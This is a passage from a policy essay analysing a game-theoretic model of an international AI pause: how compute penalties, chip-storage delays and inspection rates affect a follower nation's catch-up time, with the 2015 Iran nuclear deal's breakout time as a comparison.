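This delay is small for such a large penalty. The square root reduces the penalty's effect first, and diffusion reduces it further, because in this model diffusion needs no compute and so continues at its old rate. Even the 350-fold penalty that Lucid Computing gives as a lower bound for its traffic cap makes the follower take less than three times as long.

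The last column shows how the penalty interacts with chip growth in the full model. Compute quadruples in a year, so a follower with k = 4 is where it would have been 12 months earlier without a limit. Its catch-up time is just under 16 months at the start of the pause, 12 months after a year and 8.61 months after two years. The penalty extends cooperation by much more than the four months it adds to the catch-up time on the first day. With k = 3, cooperation would last until about month 28 instead of month 18.9. With k = 4, it would last until the scheduled restart is too close for a breakout to succeed.

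A longer window also lowers the rate of findings needed for deterrence. With k = 4, the leader could deter a breakout on the first day with about 0.024 findings a month instead of 0.032. The rate from nuclear history, 0.028, lies between the two, so inspectors working at that rate would be slightly too slow without the limit but fast enough with it.

These results are based on the assumption that the penalty slows all the follower's research. A traffic cap slows only training runs that are too large for one unit of a data centre, while most research compute goes to other work. If these large runs take 30 percent of the follower's research compute, a fourfold penalty on them raises its total compute needs only 1.9-fold, and growth in the number of chips offsets that increase in less than six months.

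The model may also underrate a compute penalty, because diffusion requires compute too: a lab that learns a rival's method still has to train a model with it. If a fourfold penalty (k = 4) halved the speed of diffusion as well as that of the follower's own research, catching up would take twice as long, or 24 months. The true catch-up time at k = 4 is probably between 16 and 24 months, depending on how much the follower can adopt without large training runs.

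A follower with very little compute also comes close to the leader long before overtaking it. Diffusion alone would close about 80 percent of the gap in 12 months. If an AI model slightly weaker than the leader's is dangerous enough, a compute penalty gives the leader little extra time, and a limit on copying would give it more. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, about the same as k = 3 does in the full model.

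In Plan A, however, the AI Futures Project recommends making all AI research public under an international agreement, partly to make verification easier. If publication doubled the rate of diffusion, the constant-speed catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about eight. The effect would be smaller if China could steal the research anyway.

### A limit that delays the follower directly

An agreement could instead require steps that take time no matter how many chips a country has. For example, the two powers could keep some of their chips disconnected and in storage, so that a breakout would have to begin with months of installation. In the constant-speed version, each month the follower is stalled adds a full month to the catch-up time, and a delay of 4.4 months would match a fourfold compute penalty. In the full model, the delay needed at the start of the pause would be a little over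 five months, because chips continue to accumulate while the follower waits.

Short delays are still valuable. In the same extension of the model, one month of forced delay would prolong cooperation from month 18.9 to about month 22, and two months to about month 26. These delays roughly offset the time the leader needs to restart. A government that knows it would need two months to reassemble its own research programme can ask for storage rules that would also delay a cheat by two months.

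More chips can't shorten this kind of delay, as long as the work of reinstalling them can't be sped up. A follower can overcome a compute penalty with more chips, however, and in Gan's pause it gets them by waiting. The leader's chips may be in storage too, which would weaken the forced delay. If both sides need the same two months to start, the leader gains only the part of the follower's delay that it has already discovered and used.

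The penalty factor of an ordinary training run doesn't fit neatly into either of these two cases. With k = 3 and a fixed number of chips, the 90-day example run finishes six months late. If the follower must complete that run to overtake the leader, and makes no other progress in the meantime, the leader gains about six months. Under the square-root rule, the leader gains only about three months from the same penalty. The rule models research as many projects that can substitute for one another, whereas a single run needs a fixed amount of compute. The six-month figure is more plausible when the follower already knows how to build the model and only needs to train it.

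### Iran's breakout time

Negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran around a response window, measured as "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Centrifuges enrich the uranium, and the work they do is the number of machines multiplied by time. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* put breakout time at 6.8 months with 9,000 centrifuges, ten months with 6,104 and a year with 5,060. All three come to about 61,000 centrifuge-months.

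The deal limited Iran to 5,060 centrifuges for enriching uranium and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium (Arms Control Association, *Appendix D*). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), these limits would have kept breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the US National Security Council at the time, wrote that the year was meant to leave enough time "to generate an international response". The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and by 2022 its breakout time was as little as a week.

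The Iran nuclear deal shows that governments can agree on a response window and translate it into limits on machines. It also supports the idea that the window closes as machines and half-finished material accumulate. Iran's low-enriched uranium was similar to diffusion in Gan's model because it gave Iran a head start that required no further work. The deal also contained a direct delay. Iran could keep thousands of surplus centrifuges, but Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* points out that installing and balancing them would have taken considerable time.

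Cutting capacity causes less delay in AI than in uranium enrichment. Halving the number of centrifuges doubles the time needed for the same work, while halving the follower's compute lengthens a 12-month catch-up time by only about two months. The Iran deal also capped the number of machines, which Gan's pause doesn't do. And a country keeps what it has learned. The State Department expected Iran's breakout time to stay below a year even if Iran obeyed the limits again, because it had gained experience with better centrifuges.

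A larger problem is that breakout time was based on Iran using its declared plants. American officials long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, a route known as "sneak-out". Gan's follower combines elements of both routes, advancing in secret but with its country's whole growing stock of chips. It could hardly do that under Plan A, because nearly all the chips would be in data centres that the other side inspects, where inspectors should find a forbidden programme quickly.

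A secret project would have much less compute. An estimate quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* puts China's hidden share at 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This doesn't contradict Gan's figure, because a decisive advantage is a more distant goal than overtaking a frozen frontier. But Gan's timeline fits an agreement with weak inspections better than it fits Plan A as intended.

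### Whether overtaking the leader is decisive

In May 2025, US intelligence thought Iran could produce enough uranium for a bomb in less than a week. It estimated that a finished weapon would take nine months, as Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026) reported in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*.

Gan's model similarly measures a different event from the one that matters. It counts a breakout as a success once the follower passes the leader's frozen model. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader notices nothing for the full 36 months. The follower gets ahead for a time, but then it has nobody left to learn from, and its own research is only 13 percent as fast as the leader's. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6.

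As Gan acknowledges, a follower's breakout is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is enough, for example because a country can use it to disable its rival's programme. If the winner is whoever first builds AI that surpasses human scientists, the follower has no reason to cheat in this example, and timing doesn't matter.

The payoffs are also assumptions. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and small changes to the stakes greatly change when cooperation ends. If the leader expects 55 percent of control after a race instead of 50 percent, the follower has less to gain from cooperation, which then ends at month 10.8. If full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, the AI Futures Project's figure, the leader would at first prefer waiting to racing, even after catching the follower cheating. Its threat to restart becomes believable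 only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

The calibration may also make the follower too weak. It sets the follower's own research speed at what the leader could achieve with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, but China has about a fifth to a seventh of America's compute. If Chinese labs used that compute as well as American ones, the square-root rule would put their research at roughly 38 to 45 percent of the American speed. In Gan's closest case, at 42 percent, the follower would need 7.6 months to catch up at the start, and cooperation ends after two and a half months. If Scher and colleagues are right that China would catch up in about six months, the catch-up time is below the 6.89 months needed for cooperation from the first day, and the two countries would need cheaper monitoring or a limit on training before they could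 agree to pause.
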